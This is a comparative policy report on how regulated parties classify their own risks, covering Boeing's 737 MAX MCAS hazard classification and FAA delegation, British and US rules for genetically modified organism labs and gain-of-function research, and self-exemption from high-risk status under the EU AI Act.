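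The NRC's July 2026 licensing proposal would let some applicants match quality assurance to each piece of equipment's importance from the start. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes the new rules, called Appendix T, as a voluntary alternative to the quality-assurance requirements in force since 1970. They would also let the NRC stop overseeing suppliers where it considered this appropriate. That could save effort on unimportant parts, but supplier checks are one of the few ways to find a manufacturing fault before the same part is installed in several systems.

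## The Boeing 737 MAX flight-control software

Aircraft makers classify failures by how much harm they could do, and the class determines how rare each failure must be. For the 737 MAX, Boeing had to classify the unintended activation of the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing chose the second-lowest of four classes because it expected pilots to correct the problem within seconds. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

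### Four classes of failure

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs in the United States. For each function of a new design, the manufacturer's engineers consider what would happen if it stopped working or worked at the wrong time, then assign each failure to a class. The probabilities below are the industry's usual limits.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | What it means for the design |
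|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | No numerical analysis needed |
| Major | Less control, less redundancy or a heavier workload | 1 in 100,000 | One sensor may be enough |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million | Usually needs backup equipment |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | No single fault may cause it |

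If a sensor gives a falsely high reading once in 200,000 flight hours, software that relies on it alone meets the limit for a major failure but fails 50 times as often as the limit for a hazardous one allows. If the failure were catastrophic, the design would be unacceptable however reliable the sensor was. Because the limits are per flight hour, a fleet that flies a million hours a year could have ten major failures of one type every year, which is tolerable only if crews can deal with all of them.

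The FAA issued its guidance on these assessments in 1988 and did not replace it until 2024. The guidance let makers assume that pilots would respond correctly to a failure if, among other conditions, the controls and warnings minimised crew errors, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator. Aviation therefore uses a mitigated classification, which can count the pilot as a safeguard.

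### Company employees who act for the FAA

Federal law lets the FAA delegate certification work. Under its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, a unit of Boeing employees checks on the FAA's behalf whether Boeing's designs comply with the rules. These employees work for Boeing but represent the regulator, whereas EDF's internal panels in France advised EDF's own managers.

Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people in 2019. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA had set up this review after the crashes, with its own staff and specialists from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The reviewers found that the office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new engineers with little certification experience.

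Boeing's 91 certification plans set out how the company would show compliance. The FAA at first let a Boeing unit accept about 40 percent of the plans, and by November 2016 it was letting the unit accept 79 of them, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation.

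Boeing's procedures also made it harder for unit members to talk to the FAA. Members first had to try to settle questions inside the company. They could contact the FAA directly only to understand one of the agency's documented methods, and then had to summarize the conversation for the unit.

### How the pilot lowered the class

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this. It monitored the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle was too high during manual flight with the wing flaps retracted, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

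Boeing classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major, even if MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as it could. It told the NTSB that pilots would notice the movement from the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier controls, and could then level the aircraft with the control column or the electric trim switches. If the movement continued, Boeing expected them to recognise a "runaway stabiliser" and follow the existing procedure, which included switching off the stabiliser's electric motor.

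This reasoning depended on how quickly pilots would act. FAA guidance for test flights often assumes that pilots take one second to recognise a fault and three more to react, and Boeing used those four seconds as a design assumption. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move about 1.1 degrees before the pilot responded, which Boeing considered manageable.

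The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the four-second figure. Test pilots know which fault is coming and how to respond, unlike airline pilots on a routine flight. FAA studies had found that private pilots could take many seconds, sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. A NASA study of airline pilots also found times much longer than those assumed in the guidance. Yet manufacturers had to justify their assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

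Boeing had contrary evidence of its own. One of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator in November 2012, and judged the result catastrophic. A Boeing document from July 2015 said that pilots typically reacted in about four seconds, but that a reaction slower than ten seconds could leave them unable to stop the aircraft from going too fast. The same failure could therefore be major or catastrophic depending on how quickly the pilot reacted, and the maximum allowed probability is 10,000 times lower for a catastrophic failure than for a major one.

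The single sensor was acceptable because Boeing assumed that pilots would respond promptly. On that assumption, the failure was classified as major, and Boeing's assessment did not require redundant sensors. If Boeing had assumed a slow response, or none, the failure would have been classified as catastrophic, and the rule against single faults would have excluded the design. The British rule on unmitigated consequence would have had the same effect, since it ignores human intervention.

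However, a rule that ignored pilots entirely would be hard to apply to aircraft, because flying depends on people responding to events. A narrower objection is that Boeing relied on a particular response without testing it in realistic conditions. Its simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor fault that could cause it. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor also set off a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts about conflicting airspeed and altitude readings. This was a common-cause failure, because the same fault activated MCAS and distracted the pilots, who were one of the safeguards against it.

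The flights show how uncertain the pilots' response was. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely with help from a third pilot in the cockpit, who recognised the problem. On the next flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the crew countered it repeatedly before losing control.

The FAA then issued an emergency directive that told pilots to use the runaway-stabiliser procedure if a false reading moved the stabiliser, so it relied on the same human safeguard while Boeing worked on the software. Knowing the procedure was evidently not enough for the Ethiopian crew. They discussed the cut-out switches and appear to have used them, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim. Flight data suggest that they later restored electric power, after which MCAS activated again.

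### A stronger system in the same class

Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed and let it move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, managers approved a version that also worked at those speeds and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees.

The change made the pilot's reaction time more important. Under the old limit, one activation could move the stabiliser only 0.6 degrees, however long the pilot took to respond. Under the new limit, a pilot who responded in four seconds would stop it at about 1.1 degrees, but it would move the full 2.5 degrees if the pilot took more than nine seconds. If the sensor reading was still high, MCAS would activate again five seconds after the pilot stopped using the trim switches.

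Boeing told the NTSB that pilots had reassessed the hazard in a simulator after the redesign and that its classification had not changed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the low-speed version. Both can be true, since pilots can assess a failure in a simulator without anyone updating the written analysis. Boeing thought an update unnecessary because it considered high-speed flight the critical case. It also concluded that several activations were no worse than one, because the crew would restore the aircraft's trim after each.

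A broader Boeing analysis missed the single-sensor fault for another reason. It covered only the worst combination, in which one angle-of-attack sensor failed completely and the other gave a false reading. That combination was already catastrophic before Boeing added MCAS, so engineers did not update the analysis, even though MCAS had made the milder and more likely single-sensor fault much more dangerous.

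Boeing also got credit for how rarely the aircraft would leave its normal range of flight. It classified one MCAS failure as hazardous outside that range and put the chance of being there at 1 in 1,000. MCAS could therefore fail this way once in 10,000 flight hours and still meet the limit of 1 in 10 million (0.001 × 0.0001). On these figures, the hazardous failure could happen ten times as often as a major one in normal flight. The Joint Authorities Technical Review said that giving this credit was not standard practice and that the 1-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests.

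Some employees raised the right questions. In December 2015, a member of Boeing's delegated unit asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. The following June, another employee asked what would happen if the reading was wrong, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. That month, an engineer also asked whether repeated activations were a safety issue. A colleague thought not, but added that a pilot who kept counteracting the software could end up with the aircraft badly out of trim.

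Boeing had already built a version of MCAS with more safeguards for the Air Force's KC-46 tanker. It used at least two sensors, did not activate repeatedly and had less power over the stabiliser. Pilots could override it by pulling back on the control column. Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS new on the MAX, partly because the tanker already had it, but the MAX version lacked these safeguards.

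### What the FAA knew

The FAA originally planned to approve the main safety analyses for MCAS itself. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reconstructed what happened using findings from the NTSB and others.

| Date | Boeing | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| June 2013 | Employees agree to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to the older speed trim system | The committee found no evidence that the delegated employee who approved this told the FAA |
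| April 2015 | Proposes that its own unit approve the documents on the stabiliser | Keeps the right to approve the safety analysis that covers MCAS |
| 30 March 2016 | Managers approve the stronger version; hours later, a Boeing pilot asks to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | An official who does not know about the redesign agrees |
| November and December 2016 | Submits the stabiliser safety analysis | Accepts it and delegates its approval to Boeing |
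| January 2017 | Submits a revised analysis of the automatic flight controls | Rejects it because some details need correcting, and delegates the final approval |
| March 2017 | Receives the certificate | Certifies the aircraft |

According to the record of the 2013 meeting, employees chose the wording because they feared that emphasising MCAS as a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact". Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training.

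Even a diligent FAA engineer would have struggled to check Boeing's hazard classification. Boeing gave the agency a summary of its hazard assessment, while the details and assumptions stayed in internal documents. The summary arrived too late to influence the design. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, FAA specialists could not have learned from the certification documents how MCAS was built, which sensors it used or how far it could move the stabiliser. Boeing did not update its certification plans to describe the low-speed version.

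Boeing disputed the accusation of concealment. It told the House committee in September 2020 that its employees had repeatedly described MCAS to the FAA by name and called it new. Boeing also said it had told regulators about the low-speed change many times and that FAA staff had seen the new version in flight tests. The committee accepted that Boeing had not hidden the software's existence but concluded that the company had played down its importance.

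Boeing did not tell the FAA about the ten-second simulator result, and no rule specifically required it to. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about the low-speed change. A jury later acquitted the one pilot prosecutors charged. Other FAA staff could still have known about the change, since separate groups received information about MCAS and did not share it.

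The FAA's draft review after the first crash, which was never finalised, found gaps in the information from Boeing but no breach of the rules. In its preliminary summary of August 2020, the FAA did list the single sensor and the repeated activations as safety issues to resolve before the MAX flew again. The House committee took the finding of compliance as evidence against the rules, because an aircraft that met them had crashed twice within five months.

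### Whether delegation was to blame

The House committee thought the FAA had delegated too much and that Boeing's representatives had a conflict of interest. It documented four cases in which the representatives did not pass on important information, though not all broke FAA rules. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

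The Joint Authorities Technical Review was less critical of delegation itself. Most aviation authorities delegate certification work, and according to the review, "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety" if oversight is adequate. It blamed the FAA's small staff and limited knowledge of MCAS. The four-second assumption supports this view, since it came from the FAA's own guidance. An FAA engineer who applied that guidance to Boeing's summary might well have accepted "major" too.

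The reviewers believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. Delegation removed an outside reader who might have questioned the incorrect classification, although it did not cause the error. It also left the FAA dependent on employees who had reason to fear that raising a problem would hurt their careers.

### New rules on disclosure and human error

The NTSB made seven recommendations in September 2019. It wanted Boeing to reassess the MAX, taking into account all the alerts a fault could produce, and other makers to do the same for their airliners. It also asked the FAA to develop better ways of testing assumptions about pilots and to require cockpit systems that show crews what to do first. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said at the time that the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA had assumed.

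The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA examine every hazard classified as major that depends mainly on the crew's response, to see whether it could be catastrophic. This would have singled out MCAS without requiring the FAA to recheck every failure in the aircraft.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires airliner makers to tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew, including how it works and how it can fail. They must also disclose conditions that they expect to be hazardous or catastrophic, and report changes as the design develops. The duty to disclose automatic systems applies however the maker classifies a system's failures, so Boeing could not have avoided it by classifying an MCAS failure as major. A company that knowingly breaks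 these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the price of one airliner.

The act also requires the FAA to review and validate assumptions about human behaviour for a critical design feature before it delegates a finding of compliance or the review of a safety assessment, unless the task is routine. However, a feature is critical only if its failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. A maker could therefore assume that pilots would respond quickly, classify the failure as only major, and argue that the FAA need not check the assumption. MCAS would probably have counted as critical, because Boeing had classified one of its failures as hazardous.

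The act prohibits supervisors at airliner makers from interfering with the work of delegated employees. Interference includes threatening or harassing them and assigning them duties that conflict with certification work. The FAA must approve the people a company chooses for its unit, and the company cannot forbid them to contact the agency. An expert panel created by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit in ways that reduced opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings, which are harder for a regulator to detect than threats.

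### The power that Boeing lost and regained

After the crashes, the FAA withdrew a different delegated power, the issuing of *airworthiness certificates*, which confirm at the end of production that an individual aircraft is safe to operate. The FAA took over this work from Boeing's unit for the MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. Boeing kept its wider delegation, which the FAA renewed for three years in May 2025.

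From 29 September 2025, Boeing could again issue certificates for some aircraft of both types, alternating weeks with the FAA. FAA (2025) said this would free inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly and check whether employees could report problems without fear of retribution.

In July 2026, the FAA returned the power to Boeing for all new MAX and 787 aircraft, effective 20 July. It based this on eight months in which findings on production quality were comparable in the weeks when Boeing inspected the aircraft and the weeks when the FAA did (FAA (2026)). This is better evidence than a good safety record, because it compares two inspectors of similar aircraft from the same factories over the same period, much as the German study compared banks' estimates for the same borrower. However, Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results and had a strong reason to be careful. The FAA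 therefore needs to keep checking now that the trial is over, and it has promised further inspections and audits.

There is also a good argument for moving inspectors to earlier stages. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in flight because four bolts had been left out during assembly. The FAA was issuing the certificates for every new MAX at the time, but its final check had not caught the mistake.

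As Airways pointed out, the 2026 decision covers individual aircraft and does not reapprove the design of either type. The alternating weeks tested whether Boeing could recognise a badly built aircraft, but not whether its engineers would classify a design failure correctly or whether its delegated employees would tell the FAA if they disagreed.

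## Laboratory work with genetically modified organisms

In Britain, a laboratory must assign a risk class to work with genetically modified microbes before the work starts. Its biologists may not yet know how a modified microbe will behave, and may be doing the experiment to find out. The class determines how much the regulator sees and how strong the laboratory's physical containment must be.

*The Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014* set the British rules for *contained use*, which means work with genetically modified organisms behind physical, chemical or biological barriers. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates this work jointly with ministers.

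### Four classes

The person responsible for the work must ensure that its risks to people and the environment are assessed. For work with micro-organisms, the assessor then assigns the work to one of four classes. The person responsible must also get advice on the assessment from someone with relevant expertise. From class 2 upwards, the advice must come from a genetic modification safety committee. The regulations require the committee to have expertise, but do not require it to be independent of the laboratory.

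| Class | Risk | First work of this class at the premises | Later work of this class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Notify HSE of the premises and start once it acknowledges | No notification; keep the assessment on file |
| 2 | Low | Notify, then start 45 days after the acknowledgement unless the regulator objects | Notify and start once HSE acknowledges |
| 3 and 4 | Moderate and high | Wait for written consent, with a decision due within 90 days | Wait for written consent, with a decision due within 45 days |

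HSE has 10 working days to acknowledge a notification. For classes 3 and 4, the regulator must also consider comments that anyone sends within 30 days of the acknowledgement. A public register lists the notifications, and a laboratory cannot ask to keep the class of its work confidential. Modified plants and animals have no classes, but a laboratory must notify HSE if the modification makes them more dangerous to people.

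The regulator must check the class in every notification for class 2 or above, so it defers less than the NRC does when an American reactor operator screens out a change. But a large proportion of contained use is in class 1, according to HSE's *What work with GMOs requires notification?*, and once a laboratory has notified its premises, it can start new class 1 projects without telling anyone outside. It needs advice on them from only one qualified adviser, rather than a committee. Mistakes are therefore most likely to escape outside notice at the boundary between classes 1 and 2.

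### From organism to class

The assessor starts with the harmful properties of the original organism, the inserted gene and whatever carries the gene. HSE's *Guidance notes for risk assessment* tell assessors to judge the severity of possible harm separately from its likelihood. For a microbe that causes disease, this means assuming that it has already infected a susceptible person or animal. This gives an initial class. The assessor then considers how likely exposure is, given the scale of the work and the containment that goes with the initial class, and chooses the protective measures the work needs, which determine the final class.

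Suppose a laboratory wants to use a weakened virus to carry a harmless marker gene into cells in a dish. The original virus causes a mild illness, so the assessor starts at class 2 and looks up each measure in the regulations.

| Measure | Lowest containment level that requires it |
|---|---|
| Biohazard sign on the door | 2 |
| Entry for authorised staff only | 2 |
| Safety cabinet | 2, where the assessment shows a need |
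| Filter on air leaving the laboratory | 3, unless the organism does not spread through the air |
| Shower | 3, where the assessment shows a need |
| Complete change of clothing on entry and exit | 4 |

If the work needs only the first three measures, the highest number is 2 and the project is in class 2. If the assessor decides that the outgoing air also needs a filter, that one measure puts the whole project in class 3. A laboratory that has never done class 3 work may then wait 90 days or more for a decision.

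Under the British scheme, needing a safeguard raises a project's class, whereas counting one could lower the class in the nuclear and aviation cases. The laboratory cannot argue that its air filter makes the project low-risk, because the need for a filter puts the project in class 3. But the scheme also considers likelihood, scale and any weakness in the organism itself, so the class does not depend only on unmitigated consequence. If the laboratory had good evidence that its virus could neither multiply nor cause disease, it could argue that the project needed no level 2 measures and belonged in class 1.

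The laboratory's judgement of how dangerous the virus is matters a great deal, because it also determines how strict the cabinet and waste precautions should be. The weakened virus, the cabinet and the treatment of waste are therefore less separate as layers of defence in depth than they look. If the laboratory wrongly concludes that the virus is harmless, it may relax those precautions and also drop the committee and the regulator's review, so one error can weaken several layers, as at San Onofre.

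### Doubtful cases and lower classes

The British regulations implement the European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009). Under the directive, if it is unclear which class is right, the laboratory must apply the more stringent protective measures unless it produces evidence that the regulator agrees is enough to justify less stringent ones. In the example, doubt about whether the virus could regain its ability to multiply would keep the project at level 2.

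The British regulations do not repeat this rule, but they have a similar one for a laboratory that wants to leave out a measure its containment level requires. The risk assessment must show that the measure is unnecessary or impracticable, and the laboratory must justify the omission in writing and get the regulator's written agreement. When the class itself is uncertain, HSE's guidance describes contacting the regulator only as "advisable", so a British assessor who cannot decide between classes 1 and 2 gets a weaker instruction than the directive's. Such differences are common because the directive leaves the details to each country. *Daily practices Contained Use GMO licensing* (2019), a Dutch document, describes differing interpretations and requirements across Europe.

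A laboratory can lower the class itself before work begins. In HSE's guidance, this is one of three normal results of an assessment, alongside confirming the initial class and finding that the work needs more containment. If the final class is 2 or higher, the laboratory must send HSE the assessment and the committee's advice, so HSE can see why the laboratory lowered the class. If the final class is 1 and the premises are already on the register, the reasons stay in the laboratory's files, which it must keep for at least 10 years after the work ends.

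The regulations have no separate procedure for lowering the class of a project already under way. They imply that the laboratory must submit a new notification to the regulator when the class changes, for example from class 3 to class 2. If a project moved from class 2 to class 1, however, the laboratory might tell the regulator only that the class 2 work had stopped.

The regulator has strong powers to intervene if it disagrees with a laboratory's classification. When HSE asks for more information about a notification, the work cannot start or continue, except to store or destroy the organisms, until the regulator approves it in writing. The regulator can also suspend or end a project at any time, and its order stays in force while the laboratory appeals.

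### What inspectors have found

Inspectors in some European countries have found projects that nobody had notified and others in the wrong class, which could have led to insufficient containment. These findings come from a European Commission report on 2014 to 2018, when Britain was still in the EU, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2021)266* (2021). Countries inspected between 10 and 100 percent of the premises they controlled, so the findings do not give an error rate. Inspectors visited class 1 and 2 laboratories less often, and some countries checked them remotely or had no regular inspections for them. Work that a laboratory had wrongly put in class 1 or 2 was therefore among the least likely to be found.

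Britain reported one accident in that period. A needle infected someone who was preparing a modified vaccinia virus in a class 2 laboratory. Investigators found that the training, the emergency arrangements and the risk assessment for the procedures were inadequate. Class 2 work needs a committee's advice, so a committee had presumably seen the assessment and not corrected it. The findings do not show that class 2 was the wrong classification.

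The European Commission's *Report from the Commission on the experience of Member States* (2026) records no accidents from 2022 to 2024 in the countries that reported, which no longer included Britain. Inspectors still found unclear risk assessments, work that began without notification, and laboratories without approval for the containment level they needed. The Commission said these and other problems were minor and that laboratories usually corrected them quickly.

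The absence of accidents is weaker evidence than it seems. An event counts as an accident only if the release is significant, and most national authorities rely on biosafety officers to judge significance case by case. These officers typically work for the laboratory, so the accident figures depend partly on another classification by the operator. Incidents that were not counted as accidents included power cuts, small leaks and waste put in the wrong category.

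Nine countries also reported problems handling notifications, such as delays caused by staff shortages. Delays matter most for a laboratory's first class 2 project, because a wrong classification can go uncorrected if the regulator does not object within 45 days.

### American committees and research of concern

The United States relies more on conditions attached to research grants. Institutions that receive money for genetic engineering from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, must register an *institutional biosafety committee* to oversee the work. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that no overarching federal law on laboratory safety carries enforceable penalties. A separate programme regulates certain dangerous organisms and toxins,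 but federal policy does not cover most other privately funded work.

Separate policies cover *research of concern*, whose results could cause serious harm through misuse or an accident. The 2024 federal policy divided it into two categories. Category 1 covered work with certain dangerous agents if the work might, for example, make them more harmful or harder to treat. Category 2 covered work that might produce or enhance a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. The lead researcher first decided whether a project fell into either category, and a review group at the institution then checked that decision. Category 2 projects also needed review by the federal department that would fund them.

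That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous, and calling for a new policy. According to PolicyRisk's summary, agencies had to report any exceptions to the White House science office. Under the order's new grant terms, a violation could make an institution ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years.

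In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) replaced the 2024 policy with one that bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and requires outside review of projects that might turn out to be dangerous.

| Who | What they must or may do |
|---|---|
| Lead researcher | State in writing whether the project is, or might become, dangerous gain-of-function research |
| Institution | Certify the proposal and confirm that the researcher's answer is correct |
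| Funding agency | Review the answers on all proposals it is considering, and look for missed cases |
| Independent review body | Review projects that might be dangerous, normally within 90 days, and audit up to 25 percent of negative answers a year |

A researcher who answers "no" can therefore avoid the independent review unless the funding agency disagrees or an auditor selects the file. Suppose a researcher with $1 million a year in federal grants knowingly answers falsely and would lose five years' funding if caught. If auditors check a quarter of negative answers and spot every false one they check, the expected loss is $1.25 million. If they check 1 percent, it is $50,000. The policy sets a maximum of 25 percent but no minimum, so the audit's deterrent effect depends on how many files the review body chooses to audit.

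The new definition also leaves more to the researcher's judgement. Earlier policies relied on lists of agents. The 2026 policy names seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment, and applies to any biological agent if the result could have "significant negative societal consequences". A project has the "potential" for such an outcome if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". The policy can therefore cover an organism that nobody thought to list. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the federal health department, criticises the earlier policies as "complex and subjective", but deciding what counts as a non-trivial likelihood is also subjective.

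The 2025 suspension continues until agencies issue their guidance and the new review mechanisms are in place. The policy gave agencies and institutions until mid-January 2027 to finish this work. Institutions that receive federal life-science money must also look for dangerous research funded by others and report it each year. Institutions with no federal funding are only encouraged to follow similar procedures.

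NIH is also revising its biosafety rules for ordinary laboratory work. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), which closed to comments on 19 October, proposes to extend the rules from genetic engineering to all biohazards while reducing paperwork for low-risk research. Institutions would need NIH's approval for a written assurance that they will comply, and each assurance would last four years, according to an NIH comparison table (2026). This resembles ONR's practice of approving a nuclear operator's arrangements and leaving the operator to apply them.

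### Whether colleagues can judge

Both countries rely on people who may be too close to the work. A committee member may share a department with the researcher and have their own proposal coming up for review. The institution also benefits from the grant. The 2026 policy strengthens the incentive to choose a lower class, because work in the top class now gets no federal money, where it once got extra oversight. To limit the problem, the policy requires at least five expert reviewers without conflicts of interest and encourages institutions to include local residents, but a reviewer with no stake in a project still works for the institution that wants the money.

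The main argument for self-classification is that outsiders know too little about the work. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) notes that the policy puts responsibility on lead researchers, as the people who know the work. They know which strain they have and what their last experiment did, and they are often the first people an accident would harm. That is a good reason for the researcher to write the first assessment, but a weaker one for letting colleagues make the final decision, because a national body can recruit virologists from other institutions.

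Outside reviewers can also be too strict. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warned that restricting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. If a review body bans a useful project by mistake, the public may never learn what benefits the project would have had.

Firm evidence on whether different committees would classify the same project alike is hard to find, but indirect evidence suggests they may not. Seven European countries told the Commission that they had trouble interpreting the directive, partly because new techniques made it unclear which organisms it covers, although nine reported no particular difficulty. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends defined criteria for the American policy,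 which suggests that RAND expects inconsistent decisions without them. Funders could measure consistency directly by sending the same proposals to several committees.

### When results surprise the researchers

A class assigned before an experiment is partly a prediction, and the experiment can prove it wrong. In Britain, the laboratory must review its assessment immediately if it has reason to suspect the assessment is no longer valid. It must also immediately send the regulator details of any new information that could significantly affect the risks of notified work. If the project moves up to class 3, the laboratory needs written consent for the class 3 work, even if it has been running the project in class 2 for years.

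Britain was more lenient when its rules changed in 2014 and some existing projects moved up a class. HSE's *What's new about the 2014 regulations?* explains that laboratories had 90 days to notify the regulator and could usually continue working in the meantime, unless the assessment showed that the risks had increased. This was reasonable because the rule change had not made the organisms more dangerous.

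Under the American rule, a researcher whose project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop at once and tell the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. If the project has only become potentially dangerous, the researcher must still stop and inform the agency, but the 24-hour limit does not apply. A researcher or institution that fails to recognise and report an unexpected result can lose up to five years' funding.

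That penalty could apply to an honest mistake as well as to concealment. It gives researchers a reason to watch their results closely, but also a reason to avoid tests that might reveal an unwelcome property. Both countries' rules also depend on the laboratory noticing an unexpected property, and a class 1 laboratory may have no outside reviewer to catch what it misses. By the time anyone notices, the organism already exists, much as an AI developer may discover what a model can do only after training it. Stopping the experiment prevents further work, but someone still has to store the organism safely or destroy it.

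## Self-exemption under the European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, lists high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applications. A company whose system has a listed use may still decide that the system is not high-risk. It then avoids almost all the duties for high-risk systems, but it must write down its reasons and register the system in a public EU database. A British laboratory with registered premises has a similar freedom, but it can put a new project in class 1 and start work without telling the regulator.

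The list, in Annex III of the Act, covers particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The *provider* is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service. If the system is high-risk, the provider must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep technical records and make sure that people can oversee it. Organisations that use the system have duties too. A provider that exempts a recruitment tool therefore also frees the employers who buy it, which gives them a reason to prefer an exempt product. (A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product such as a medical device, but the exemption does not cover those systems.)

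For most listed high-risk uses, the provider checks its own compliance before sale, and only biometric systems may need an assessment by an outside body, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. An exemption therefore mainly saves the provider work. At a British nuclear site, by contrast, a lower category can also save months of waiting for the regulator.

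### Four conditions

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also meet one of the four conditions listed in *Article 6*, the European Commission's official online text of the provision. The examples below come from the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

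| Condition | A system that could qualify | What would disqualify it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorts school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful", or scoring them |
| (b) It improves the result of work that a person has finished | Flags errors or contradictions in the finished work | Offering a substantially different solution |
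| (c) It detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a finished human assessment without proper human review | Compares completed benefit checks with earlier ones for quality control | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
| (d) It prepares for an assessment | Gives a benefits official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending a decision in the particular case |

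Under the Commission's draft, a system that meets one of the conditions in Article 6(3) qualifies for the exemption even if some risk remains, and the provider makes no separate assessment of harm. The wording of the article could also mean that a provider must show both that the risk is low and that one of the conditions holds. Under the draft, the provider must still read the conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights, and in light of the principle that an exempt system does not materially influence a decision.

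On this reading, a system's class depends on what it does, so the provider never has to estimate how often it will fail, which removes one opportunity for bias. German banks understated default rates when lower estimates reduced the capital they had to hold, but a recruitment company cannot get an exemption by claiming that its ranking software is 99.9 percent accurate. But software can still cause harm by doing a simple task badly, and the four conditions do not measure that harm.

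A system cannot be exempted if it performs *profiling*, meaning automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, health, finances or reliability. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a judgement or prediction. The Commission gives the example of software that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions. This software could meet condition (c), but if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it is profiling them and stays high-risk.

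The Commission gives human involvement little weight. Human involvement does not affect whether a use is on the list, and a provider cannot exempt a system simply by requiring a person to check its output. The provider may cite human involvement only to show that the system's own task is narrow or preparatory, or that the system merely improves finished work. Boeing, by contrast, put a failure of its flight-control software in a lower class because it expected pilots to correct the failure.

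The stricter approach makes sense because human oversight is one of the duties attached to the high-risk class. A provider that relied on oversight to leave the class would no longer be legally required to provide that oversight. Condition (c) is a partial exception, because it lets a system influence a finished assessment if a person properly reviews the result. The Commission expects the reviewer to consider everything that went into the original assessment, along with the system's output.

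### Testing a recruitment tool

A hypothetical company sells software to employers who receive hundreds of applications for each job. The software's first version reads each CV, picks out the applicant's degrees and previous jobs, and stores them in a database that recruiters can search.

The company first finds this use on the list, in point 4(a) of Annex III, which covers systems for analysing and filtering job applications. It then checks for profiling. The software copies facts from the CV without judging the applicant, so it is probably not profiling. Finally, the company looks for a condition that fits. Condition (a) could apply because organising CVs is a narrow procedural task, and condition (d) could apply because the task comes before anyone assesses the applicants. The Commission lists a tool of this kind among its exempt examples. It cites condition (d), which covers preparatory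 tasks, but describes the task as narrow and procedural.

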